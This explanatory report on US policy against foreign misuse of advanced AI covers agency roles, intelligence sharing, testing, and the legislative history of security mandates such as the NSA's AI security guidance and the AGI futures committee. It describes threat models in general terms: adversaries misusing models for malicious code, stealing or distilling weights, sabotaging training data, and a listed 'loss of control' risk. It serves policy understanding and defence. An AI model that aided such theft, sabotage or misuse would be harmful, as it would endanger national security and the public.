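# National security threats from advanced AI and government plans to anticipate foreign misuse

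## The threats and the agencies responsible for them

Foreign misuse of advanced AI is the use of AI by a foreign state, or by a group it backs or shelters, to attack, spy on, deceive or build weapons against another country. Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems, which the industry calls frontier models. They can write software, find weaknesses in computer networks, explain laboratory methods and produce convincing text, pictures and speech. A foreign intelligence service can use most of these skills as readily as a business can. Much of the planning against such misuse takes place in the United States, where the companies with the strongest models are based, and several agencies with very different powers are responsible for it.

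American intelligence officials now treat AI as a central driver of power and risk. In their March 2026 annual threat assessment, they called China the most capable competitor in AI and judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief, a news outlet that covers intelligence.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change applies to the executive branch's own documents but not to statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so an office can have two names. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become CAISSI, with the same job. The National Security Agency (NSA) launched its office for defending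 AI systems as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which is also its name in law.

### Four dangers

"There isn't one AI threat, there's a whole portfolio," Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief. She was referring to adversaries who use AI for hacking and influence, steal or copy American models, or race for military applications. For planning, it helps to divide the threats into four slightly different categories, because a remedy for one often does nothing about another.

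Foreign actors can misuse American models. For example, a hacker working for a foreign intelligence service might open an account with an American company, probably under a false name, and ask its model to write malicious code or a thousand persuasive messages. Because the company runs the model on its own computers, it can see the requests, refuse them, close the account and tell the authorities. The government can help most by giving the company leads on whom to look for.

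None of that helps when foreign actors build or download their own models. A state with good laboratories can train its own, and a group without a laboratory can use an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it without a company monitoring its use. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief reported assessments that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to six months, while the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months. If those figures are about right, blocking a foreign actor from an American model delays its access to a given level of ability by months rather than years.

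Another threat is the theft or sabotage of American models. A thief can copy a model's weights. A cheaper method is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy some of the original's ability. A saboteur corrupts the training data or the software around a model so that it fails its legitimate users. People confuse distillation with misuse partly because it can look like ordinary customer activity, but the remedies differ. A company guards against theft by restricting access, vetting staff and limiting bulk use. Screening for dangerous requests, which is meant to catch misuse, would miss a distiller who asks only harmless questions.

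The last danger, which involves no attack, is that American officials could learn too late that a rival country has a model able to do something they thought was years off. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it does not release, so the true gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. This is a problem for intelligence collection and analysis, and companies can do little about it.

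Legislators tend to list harms rather than sort them. A good specimen is the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill numbered S. 4615 that Senator Tom Cotton reported from the Select Committee on Intelligence on 20 May 2026. Section 701 concerns a trial in which the NSA would share intelligence with AI companies, and to fix what counts as "threat information" the drafters wrote a definition in five parts:

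- efforts by foreign adversary countries to use companies' products or research to make synthetic media for influence campaigns, run hacking campaigns, design weapons or strengthen surveillance;
- threats from those countries to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its supply chain, including signs of a break-in on a company's network;
- covert or fraudulent access by "foreign entities of concern" to carry off technology, which includes extracting a model's abilities to build a foreign one;
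- sabotage by such entities of AI systems, or of the data, software and computers behind them;
- observations from vendors and researchers about malicious activity of this kind.

The first item is misuse, the next three are kinds of theft and sabotage, and the last is a source of information rather than a harm. Misuse counts only when an adversary country is behind it, so a terrorist group acting for itself seems to be excluded, while theft and sabotage by "entities" also count. Influence campaigns are included here but not in section 704 of the same bill, which would have the NSA's AI Security Center advise companies about foreign hacking, weapons work and surveillance.

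The larger gap is that the trial hardly covers a foreign state's own models or the risk of surprise. One could stretch the phrase about products of "other entities" to cover a downloaded model, but the trial deals with exploitation of access to American systems. That is defensible in a scheme for sharing intelligence with American companies, which cannot do much about a model on a computer in Shanghai, but someone else then has to deal with those two dangers.

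### Who collects, who tests, who warns

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, is mainly responsible for tracking foreign AI threats. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump told the DNI to give priority to foreign AI at every level, from chips and data centres to applications and foreign governments' AI policies. The DNI sets priorities and coordinates the analysis, but other agencies do most of the collecting. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues foreign spies inside the United States. The Defense Department, which the executive branch now also calls the Department of War, has its own intelligence agencies.

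S. 4615 would add to these duties. Under section 709 the DNI, working with the CIA, the NSA and others, would have to assess the risks in writing at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. Under section 708 the DNI's research arm would study what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with American intelligence systems. Agencies have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. Under section 710 the NSA, consulting the CIA and FBI, would check whether that procedure can handle flaws in AI systems.

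CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is chiefly responsible for testing. It runs unclassified evaluations of American and adversary systems, focusing on hacking, biological and chemical risks. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older ones, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

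The center is small for this role. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its budget in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told AP that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. No statute guarantees the center's existence. A bill from the House Science Committee would do so and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

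The NSA is responsible for classified testing. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and had the NSA's director decide which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Energy Department's national laboratories contribute supercomputers and the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons. They are also the base of the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented as a way to speed up science with AI, and which NSPM-11 extends to national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a joint task force that brings together experts from Energy, Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health to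 test models.

Several agencies share responsibility for warning companies. The NSA's AI Security Center has a legal duty to write guidance on defending AI systems against attacks. In NSPM-11, Trump directed the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA, acting through that center, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, rehearsing attacks and helping to vet staff. The FBI tells victims about intrusions it discovers. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alerts businesses and public bodies to software flaws and attacks. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software. In NSPM-11, Trump also asked the agencies to coordinate their approaches to industry, but only "when practicable", so a company could still hear from several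 of them or from none.

The legal basis for such exchanges has also weakened. The 2015 law that set up voluntary sharing of cyberthreat indicators between companies and government expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress was still considering renewing it in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

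### Who can compel anyone

Very few of these agencies can compel companies to act. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police and subpoena powers, and section 308 of S. 4615 would put the same limits on the DNI. CAISI tests what developers agree to show it. When the NSA's director designates a covered frontier model, the developer is invited but not required to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

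Some agencies have powers to compel, but these are limited. The FBI can investigate crimes and, with prosecutors and courts, obtain warrants and subpoenas. Trump's June order directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the harm, and American courts can seldom reach foreign intelligence officers. CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies, while rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are offered tools and help. The Commerce Department can refuse an export licence.

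The Defense Department has the strongest leverage over AI companies, because they want its contracts. It can write security requirements into those contracts, and it can also designate a company a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 it did this to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to lift restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Cipher Brief reported that officials had never before applied that label to an American company. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware, and lawsuits followed. The dispute was about how the American government could use the models. The designation is a clumsy way to stop foreign misuse, since it affects only companies that sell to the government and works by cutting them off.

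The agencies that know the most about foreign intelligence services have the least authority over American firms. Congress broadly intended this, because it has long wanted to keep intelligence agencies out of domestic life. As a result, no agency described here has standing power to require a developer to submit a model for testing or to hold back its release in the United States.

### How an order to plan becomes law

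Congress can readily give orders to the agencies. A planning mandate is a law that tells an agency to write a strategy, guidance or report by a set date. It usually begins as a standalone bill, and most standalone bills never become law. In June 2026, Siskind praised two standalone bills, one for congressional review of advanced chip sales to adversaries and one against distillation. Both had bipartisan support but were still waiting for action.

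A sponsor has a better chance if a committee adds the text to a bill that Congress expects to pass. For intelligence matters, that bill is the Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA), the yearly law that authorises the intelligence agencies' activities and, in a classified schedule, their budgets. Congress often passes the IAA as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the equivalent law for the military. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe it as one of the few "must-pass" bills of any year and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026. Members have long used it for matters well beyond the armed forces. The programme that secured weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union began as a proposed amendment to an NDAA, and the 2019 act effectively barred the government from using equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese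 telecommunications firms.

The NSA's AI Security Center illustrates the last two steps. A proposal to write it into law appeared in June 2024 as section 505 of a separate intelligence bill, now defunct, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505*). Congress then enacted the provision in that year's defense act (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*). S. 4615 would amend section 6504, starting the cycle again. The 2026 defense act also carried a block of intelligence provisions, including one that directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by nation states.

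Negotiators can also drop proposals before a bill passes, as they did with one to override state AI laws shortly before the 2026 act passed. The House and Senate write separate versions and must agree on one text, and in late November 2026 they were still negotiating the defense and intelligence bills for 2027.

Congress can order work in an authorisation act without funding it, because the money comes through separate appropriations acts. Section 1535 of the 2026 act required the Defense Department to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, including the direction adversaries are taking, and to report by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the section provided no dedicated staff or budget.

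### What binds and what lasts

A law can bind both agencies and private companies. Repealing one is slow because it takes another law, with majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. But many laws expire on a set date. The committee under section 1535, for example, ends on 31 December 2027.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can make agencies act within weeks. In June 2026, for example, Trump gave several of them 30 days to act on cyber defence. An order can bind companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Trump revoked it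 within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In his own order of June 2026, by contrast, he specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance.

A presidential memorandum has much the same force inside the government as an executive order and differs mostly in form. The government must publish executive orders of general effect, while a national security memorandum can stay secret in whole or in part, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. A memorandum is also just as easy to undo, and Trump undid Biden's memorandum on AI and national security in one sentence of NSPM-11. Both June 2026 documents end with a disclaimer of any enforceable right, so an outsider cannot sue an agency for ignoring them.

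A company can disregard the terms of a voluntary accord or leave it by ceasing to cooperate. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but AP reported that by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Outsiders may be unable to judge compliance. Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework under the June order in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. However, voluntary accords are quick to arrange and have given government testers access to unreleased models that no statute entitles them to see.

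People hold four main views on what government should do with these tools. Some want Congress to order agencies to plan. Others want the White House to lead by acting quickly and relying on voluntary cooperation. A third group wants binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. A fourth thinks that the threat is overstated or that security agencies are the wrong answer to it. The groups disagree on four questions of fact: how much advanced AI has added to foreign attacks, whether intelligence agencies can give early warning, whether anyone can keep powerful models and findings from foreign rivals, and whether agencies carry out the plans that Congress orders.

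## The view that Congress should order agencies to plan, and its record since 2019

People who want Congress to order agencies to plan worry mainly that no one is clearly responsible for doing it. Several agencies each handle part of the foreign AI problem, few of them can compel anyone to act, and presidents rewrite their instructions every few years. Supporters want a named official to work out in advance what the government would do if, say, Chinese intelligence copied the weights of the best American model. Otherwise, they argue, the government will plan its response in a hurry after the theft.

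The view has supporters in both parties. They include Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and two House members from Illinois, Republican Darin LaHood and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to Trump, also supports it, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Such a mixed group can agree on requiring a strategy because the duty to write it falls on the government rather than on companies, and the requirement leaves open what the strategy will recommend.

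A president could quickly order the same plan, but supporters prefer a law because Congress can use it to set a deadline and name the official responsible, so that the NSA, for example, does not assume the Commerce Department is doing the work. A law also stays in force when a new president takes office, whereas Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term. If the law requires an agency to report to a committee, members can press for the report when it is late and question the officials who wrote it if it lacks detail.

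They also think time is short. In September 2026, Young warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

These arguments support a well-drafted mandate, but Congress can just as easily pass one with no deadline, no reporting requirement and no definition of the problem, and sometimes it has. Much therefore depends on the wording and on which proposals Congress passed.

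### A commission, a deepfake report and three failed plans

The first large planning exercise was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created it in the defense act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018. Its 15 members began work in 2019 under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report, in March 2021, they told Congress and the new president that the country was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commission outlasted a change of president, as supporters of mandates say a statutory body will. But its members could only make recommendations, and it closed in October 2021.

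Congress gave a narrower order in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which included an intelligence authorization act and became law in December 2019. The DNI had 180 days to report on deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI. The report had to cover the danger to national security and how foreign governments were using or might use deepfakes. The DNI also had to notify the intelligence committees of credible evidence that a foreign actor was aiming deepfakes at American elections. In a separate section, Congress authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology.

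The deepfake order is drafted much as supporters want. It made one official responsible, set a deadline, specified what the committees would receive, and kept the duty to notify them in force after the report. But it covered only one technique, so the DNI could have complied in full without telling Congress anything about AI-assisted hacking or weapons work.

The next bills were more ambitious and did worse. S. 2346, a Senate bill of July 2023, would have required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to write a strategy to prepare the public health system for AI threats, including biological ones. In 2024 Representatives Zach Nunn, a Republican from Iowa, and Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI PLAN Act. According to the Augusta Free Press, it would have required the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments to write a national strategy against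 AI-generated misinformation, fraud and financial crime. The dangers its sponsors listed included voice cloning, synthetic identities, foreign election interference and false signals that disrupt markets. The departments would also have told Congress what enforcement already existed, recommended new laws and published advice for businesses.

"America must develop a plan now," Nunn said. Neither bill passed, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The AI PLAN Act also would have given the work to three departments jointly, apparently as equals, which loses much of the advantage of naming who is responsible. None of the three is mainly an intelligence agency, although the sponsors justified the bill by pointing to state-backed hackers from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

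A proposal of June 2024 would have dealt with a more practical matter, which is whom a company should call. It was one section of an intelligence bill, and its text is in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024). The president would have had 180 days to issue procedures by which AI vendors, commercial users and independent researchers could alert the government to several kinds of trouble:

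- someone using an AI system to write or refine malicious software;
- signs that an intruder had compromised an AI system or its supply chain;
- someone using AI to design or acquire toxic molecules or pathogens;
- suspected foreign influence campaigns that relied on AI;
- any other crime that AI made easier or that had an AI system as its target.

Reporting would have been voluntary. Agencies could also have warned vendors about foreign exploitation of the vendors' systems. The provision that might have mattered most required the president to brief Congress on which agency would lead the outreach for each kind of problem. Current law contains no such list of lead agencies.

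Section 504 failed, but section 505, on the AI Security Center, became law that December as section 6504. One likely reason is that the NSA had already opened the center in 2023, so Congress only had to write into law what the agency was already doing. Section 504 would have made the White House decide which department did what.

The center is also the best evidence that a statute gives an office some protection. Trump took office a month after section 6504 became law and undid much of Biden's AI policy, but he kept the center and gave it more to do in June 2026. This fits the supporters' claim but doesn't prove it, because CAISI survived the same change of president without a statute, though with a new name and little money. A statute might have settled CAISI's role, but it probably wouldn't have settled its budget.

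### How the AI security playbook changed on its way into law

The clearest example of what Congress will and will not order is a proposal that went through four versions in six months. On 11 June 2025 LaHood introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, with Krishnamoorthi, John Moolenaar (a Republican) and Josh Gottheimer (a Democrat). The bill directed the NSA, through the AI Security Center, to write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for defending the most dangerous AI from theft.

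The playbook would cover advanced AI with abilities that, in the NSA director's judgment, "would pose a grave national security threat" if the AI were stolen. The sponsors gave as examples systems that match or beat human experts in hacking, persuasion, research, self-improvement, acting autonomously, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. They were concerned about theft by states and "other highly resourced actors", which would include a rich criminal group. They defined theft as any unauthorised copying of a model, its weights, its architecture or the main ideas behind its algorithms. It could happen through hacking, an insider or "exploitation of public interfaces", a phrase broad enough to cover distillation.

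The NSA would have had to find the weak points in AI data centres and at the leading developers, work out which components or ideas would help a thief most, and set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. Its staff would have had to read the companies' safety frameworks, interview experts, hold round tables and visit AI facilities. The visits and interviews were meant to "assess and anticipate" what highly advanced systems could do. A first report would have been due to the intelligence committees 90 days after enactment and a final one after 270, with a version for the public.

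The NSA's last tasks on the list were unusual. It was to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI, and then describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government environment. The description had to cover the protection of weights, staff vetting and security clearances, access controls, counterintelligence, and "contingency and emergency response plans".

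The sponsors asked only for a description of a government-run project, and they specified that the passage on security levels authorised no regulation or enforcement. The contingency plans covered emergencies at the imagined facility, not outside events such as a Chinese breakthrough. Still, it was a serious question to put to an intelligence agency. A company can probably defend itself against ordinary criminals, but if a model became valuable enough for a foreign state to spend years trying to steal it, officials might want the government to hold it, and they would need to know beforehand what that involved.

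#### The House committee's version

The House Intelligence Committee included nearly all of this in section 411 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), H.R. 5167, which it reported on 28 November 2025. The committee kept the same definitions and the study of a government-run project, except for the contingency and emergency response plans. It gave the NSA more time, with 180 days for the first report and a year for the last. It also told the NSA's director to consult other agencies as appropriate, including CAISI, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls.

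#### The Senate bill

Nine days earlier, senators had introduced S. 3202, a bill with almost the same name but rather different requirements. AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) describes the playbook as "guidance", which the NSA would have to distribute as well as write. The bill covers sabotage as well as theft, and it extends beyond the models to the AI supply chain, which it defines to include training data, software frameworks and the computers that run the models.

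S. 3202 dropped the government-run project but kept some of its contents. H.R. 3919 listed the protection of weights, staff vetting, access control and counterintelligence as things to consider for a hypothetical government facility. S. 3202 turned them into advice for anyone with dangerous AI to protect, chiefly the companies that have it now, so it might have been the more useful bill for a developer. It also kept the House definition of dangerous AI and two report dates, at 180 and 365 days.

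#### What became law

Trump signed the defense act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Section 6601, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the AI Security Center to develop security guidance against theft by "nation-state adversaries", in addition to its existing tasks under section 6504. Much of the wording resembles the Senate bill's. The NSA must identify vulnerabilities specific to AI, the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary, and strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from attacks.

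| | H.R. 3919 | H.R. 5167, section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Strategies ("playbook") | Strategies ("playbook") | Guidance | Guidance |
| Harm | Theft | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | States only |
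| AI covered | Systems whose theft would be a grave threat | Systems whose theft would be a grave threat | Systems whose theft would be a grave threat | "Advanced" AI, undefined |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 days and one year | 180 and 365 days | None |
| Work with outside experts | Compulsory for the NSA | Compulsory for the NSA | Compulsory for the NSA | Optional |
| Government-run project | Described, with contingency plans | Described, without contingency plans | Absent | Absent |

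The most damaging loss is probably the deadlines. Had H.R. 3919's timetable become law on 18 December 2025, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. Under the House committee's timetable, it would have been due on 18 December 2026. Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to publish the guidance, but it sets no deadline that the agency could miss and requires no report to the committees. The law keeps the named official and the durability that supporters of mandates value, but drops most of what Congress could have checked.

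Section 6601 doesn't define theft, so the NSA can decide for itself whether distillation counts. Nobody has to determine which abilities are grave enough to matter, either. Trump's June 2026 order partly restored that requirement by having the NSA's director decide which models are covered frontier models, but only by how well they can hack. The public version has also become optional, since the director may publish at "unclassified or classified levels" and choose the recipients.

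Section 6601 improves on the playbook in some ways. H.R. 3919 would have produced one document, and a document about AI security quickly becomes outdated. Section 6601 makes writing the guidance a continuing function of an existing office, allows the NSA to update it at any time, and has no expiry date. The director may also give outside partners computing power for the work, which none of the three bills offered.

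The drafters did not explain in these texts why the government-run project was dropped. Perhaps some members feared that a description would read like a blueprint for nationalising the industry, or thought the NSA was the wrong agency to write one. Either objection would have been reasonable, but the question of what the government would do with a model too dangerous for a company to guard remains unanswered, and section 6601 does not assign it to anyone. H.R. 3919 never became law as a separate bill. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) still listed it as "proposed" in January 2026.

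Even the original playbook was a plan against theft, so it would have helped little against a foreign hacker with an ordinary account at an American company, and not at all against a model that a foreign state had trained itself.

### A committee to study adversaries' future AI

In the same defense act, Congress did order the Defense Department to consider what foreign states might build. Section 1535, set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to establish a committee on AI more advanced than any that now exists. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief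 AI officer.

Most of the committee's duties concern the department's own use of AI. It must write a policy for evaluating and adopting very advanced systems, forecast the technology and the computers and chips it will need, and work out how commanders can keep control. Two concern other countries. The committee must assess where adversaries' use of AI is heading, technically and in military doctrine, "including any pursuit or development" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. It must also analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against it.

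Of the laws described here, this one comes closest to addressing strategic surprise. It also has most of what section 6601 lacks. It puts senior officials, identified by office, in charge of the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must submit a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public.

The design still has two weak points. The text defines "innovation ecosystem" but not "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term it uses in four of the six duties. Two members could disagree about whether China is one year or ten from AGI simply because they mean different things by it. Membership is also limited to the Defense Department. The committee could therefore include the NSA, which is part of the department, but not the CIA, the DNI's office or CAISI, which hold much of the evidence about foreign models.

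The committee's report goes only to the defense committees, so the intelligence committees, which oversee most of the agencies that track foreign AI, are not entitled to it. The committee submits only one report and ends eleven months later.

Congress could have used a more common tool, the National Intelligence Estimate, in which the intelligence agencies give their joint judgment on a question. In H.R. 5167, the House Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate on China's advances in biotechnology but not on its AI.

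### The bills for 2027

The U.S. Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, has a title on AI with eleven sections, six of which concern American agencies' own use of AI. For example, the DNI would review how AI helps to choose targets for lethal strikes and would send Congress a classified report every 180 days on novel uses that agencies are considering. Under section 711, agencies would have to remove models that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, unless they could add safeguards or obtained a waiver. That may well be worth doing, but it is unrelated to foreign misuse.

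The other five sections deal with parties and threats outside the agencies. Sections 701 and 704 would have the NSA share intelligence with AI companies and open a research test-bed. Section 708 would give the DNI's research arm 90 days to begin the study of hostile AI systems. The researchers would run demonstrations with frontier models and look for weaknesses that might come from faster foreign development, from criminals' access to commercial tools, or from two AI systems dealing directly with each other during an attack. They would have to brief Congress within 180 days of enactment, which would leave three months for the work if they started on the last permitted day. The work also depends on "the availability of appropriations", so it may not happen.

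Section 707 would fund research into how American intelligence agencies' own AI could accidentally start or worsen a crisis with another country, for instance by misreading satellite images when nobody had time to check. It has the same timetable and funding condition.

Section 709, on exports, is the strongest planning order in the bill because it ties the analysis to a pending decision. A late assessment, unlike a late strategy paper, could hold up a sale. The DNI's assessment would have to cover ten topics, including the buyer country's export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, and the likelihood that the technology would leak onward. The DNI would also have to produce an assessment before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government. Tying assessments to exports is a problem if there are many applications, because analysts would have to write one for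 each application at least 90 days ahead. The section does not specify whether a licence would be valid without an assessment.

Under section 710, the NSA would have 90 days to report on whether the procedure for disclosing software flaws works for flaws in AI systems. If it does not, the agency would have another 30 days to set up a new process. Its director would also have to tell Congress whether the speed at which attackers now use AI to find flaws changes the case for disclosing them.

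Some of the drafting looks hasty. In section 704 the senators told the NSA to use resources provided under the Biden order, which Trump had already revoked. They also seem to have worked from the text of section 6504 from before section 6601 changed it. If Congress passed the amendment as written, the provision requiring security guidance would cite the rules for the test-bed. Negotiators can fix this quickly, but it suggests that even the committee has trouble keeping track of its own orders.

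A statutory duty can outlast a president, but a later Congress that has lost interest can still repeal it. Committees also put repeals in their bills. S. 4615 has a section that would repeal certain report and briefing requirements, and H.R. 5167 had one for requirements described as outdated or unnecessary.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill for 2027 in July 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would expand the AI Security Center, create a chief AI officer to coordinate strategy across the intelligence agencies, and strengthen government-wide sharing of information on AI threats. It would also considerably increase funding for intelligence officers' access to frontier models.

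#### Proposals for the defense bill

Other members and groups tried to add planning orders to the defense bill. The simplest idea came from With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress. The group's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) includes a proposal to add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. This would require no new office and would give members an update every year that they could compare with the last.

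In June 2026, House members filed several amendments with the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor. James Moylan of Guam wanted the Commerce Secretary to report on China's advanced AI and its supply chains within 180 days and then yearly for three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Michael Baumgartner of Washington proposed a Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act. Its opening passage describes the dangers of adversaries' generative AI as poorly understood (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, 2026).

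Pat Harrigan of North Carolina returned to the question that negotiators had dropped from the playbook. In his amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), he asked for an assessment of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, evidently meaning the Defense Department. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff and defences against Chinese espionage. It would also cover contingency and emergency response plans, words that the House Intelligence Committee had struck out the year before. The sponsors of H.R. 3919 had asked the NSA to describe such a project, but Harrigan also wanted to know whether it would be worth having.

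Bob Latta of Ohio filed an amendment that would change antitrust law, though it sounds like a planning measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let AI companies exchange information about serious security risks without breaking the laws against collusion. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model if they first gave the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over an AI system, and theft or hostile development by certain foreign countries.

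That notice is the amendment's main requirement, and it applies only to companies that choose to coordinate a delay. No agency would have to write a plan. Price-fixing and market-sharing would remain illegal, a company that claimed the exemption would have to prove its good faith, and the government could ask a court to stop an arrangement it thought anticompetitive. The amendment would probably speed up warnings about foreign misuse, since a company that caught a foreign group probing its model could alert its competitors without first worrying about an antitrust suit.

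MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* mentions none of these amendments, though its summary of the bill the House passed on 22 July is short. It does mention a new Defense Department programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

The Senate's defense bill suggests how Congress might give its deadlines more force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found many reporting requirements in the bill, along with limits on officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. The penalty is minor, but it falls on the person responsible, and Sections 6601 and 1535 contain nothing similar.

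House Republicans were still introducing proposals in November. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four, including one for a board at CISA that would investigate major cyber incidents, find their causes and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The board would have no regulatory power. The earlier mandates mostly neglect this kind of learning from past attacks.

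#### Where the bills stand

As of 5 December 2026, neither the defense bill nor the intelligence bill for 2027 was law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. Democrats voted against it for reasons that had little to do with AI. Their leader cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget.

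After the November elections, the total for defense spending was still the most difficult point of contention, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine of the Armed Services Committee predicted that Congress would settle the policy bill and the spending bill at the same time. White House budget director Russell Vought said on 5 December that the administration still wanted $1.5 trillion and was looking at different ways to get it, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

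A late bill also attracts new demands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to add stricter chip export controls after a scandal involving the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That push could help section 709, which deals with the same exports, or displace it.

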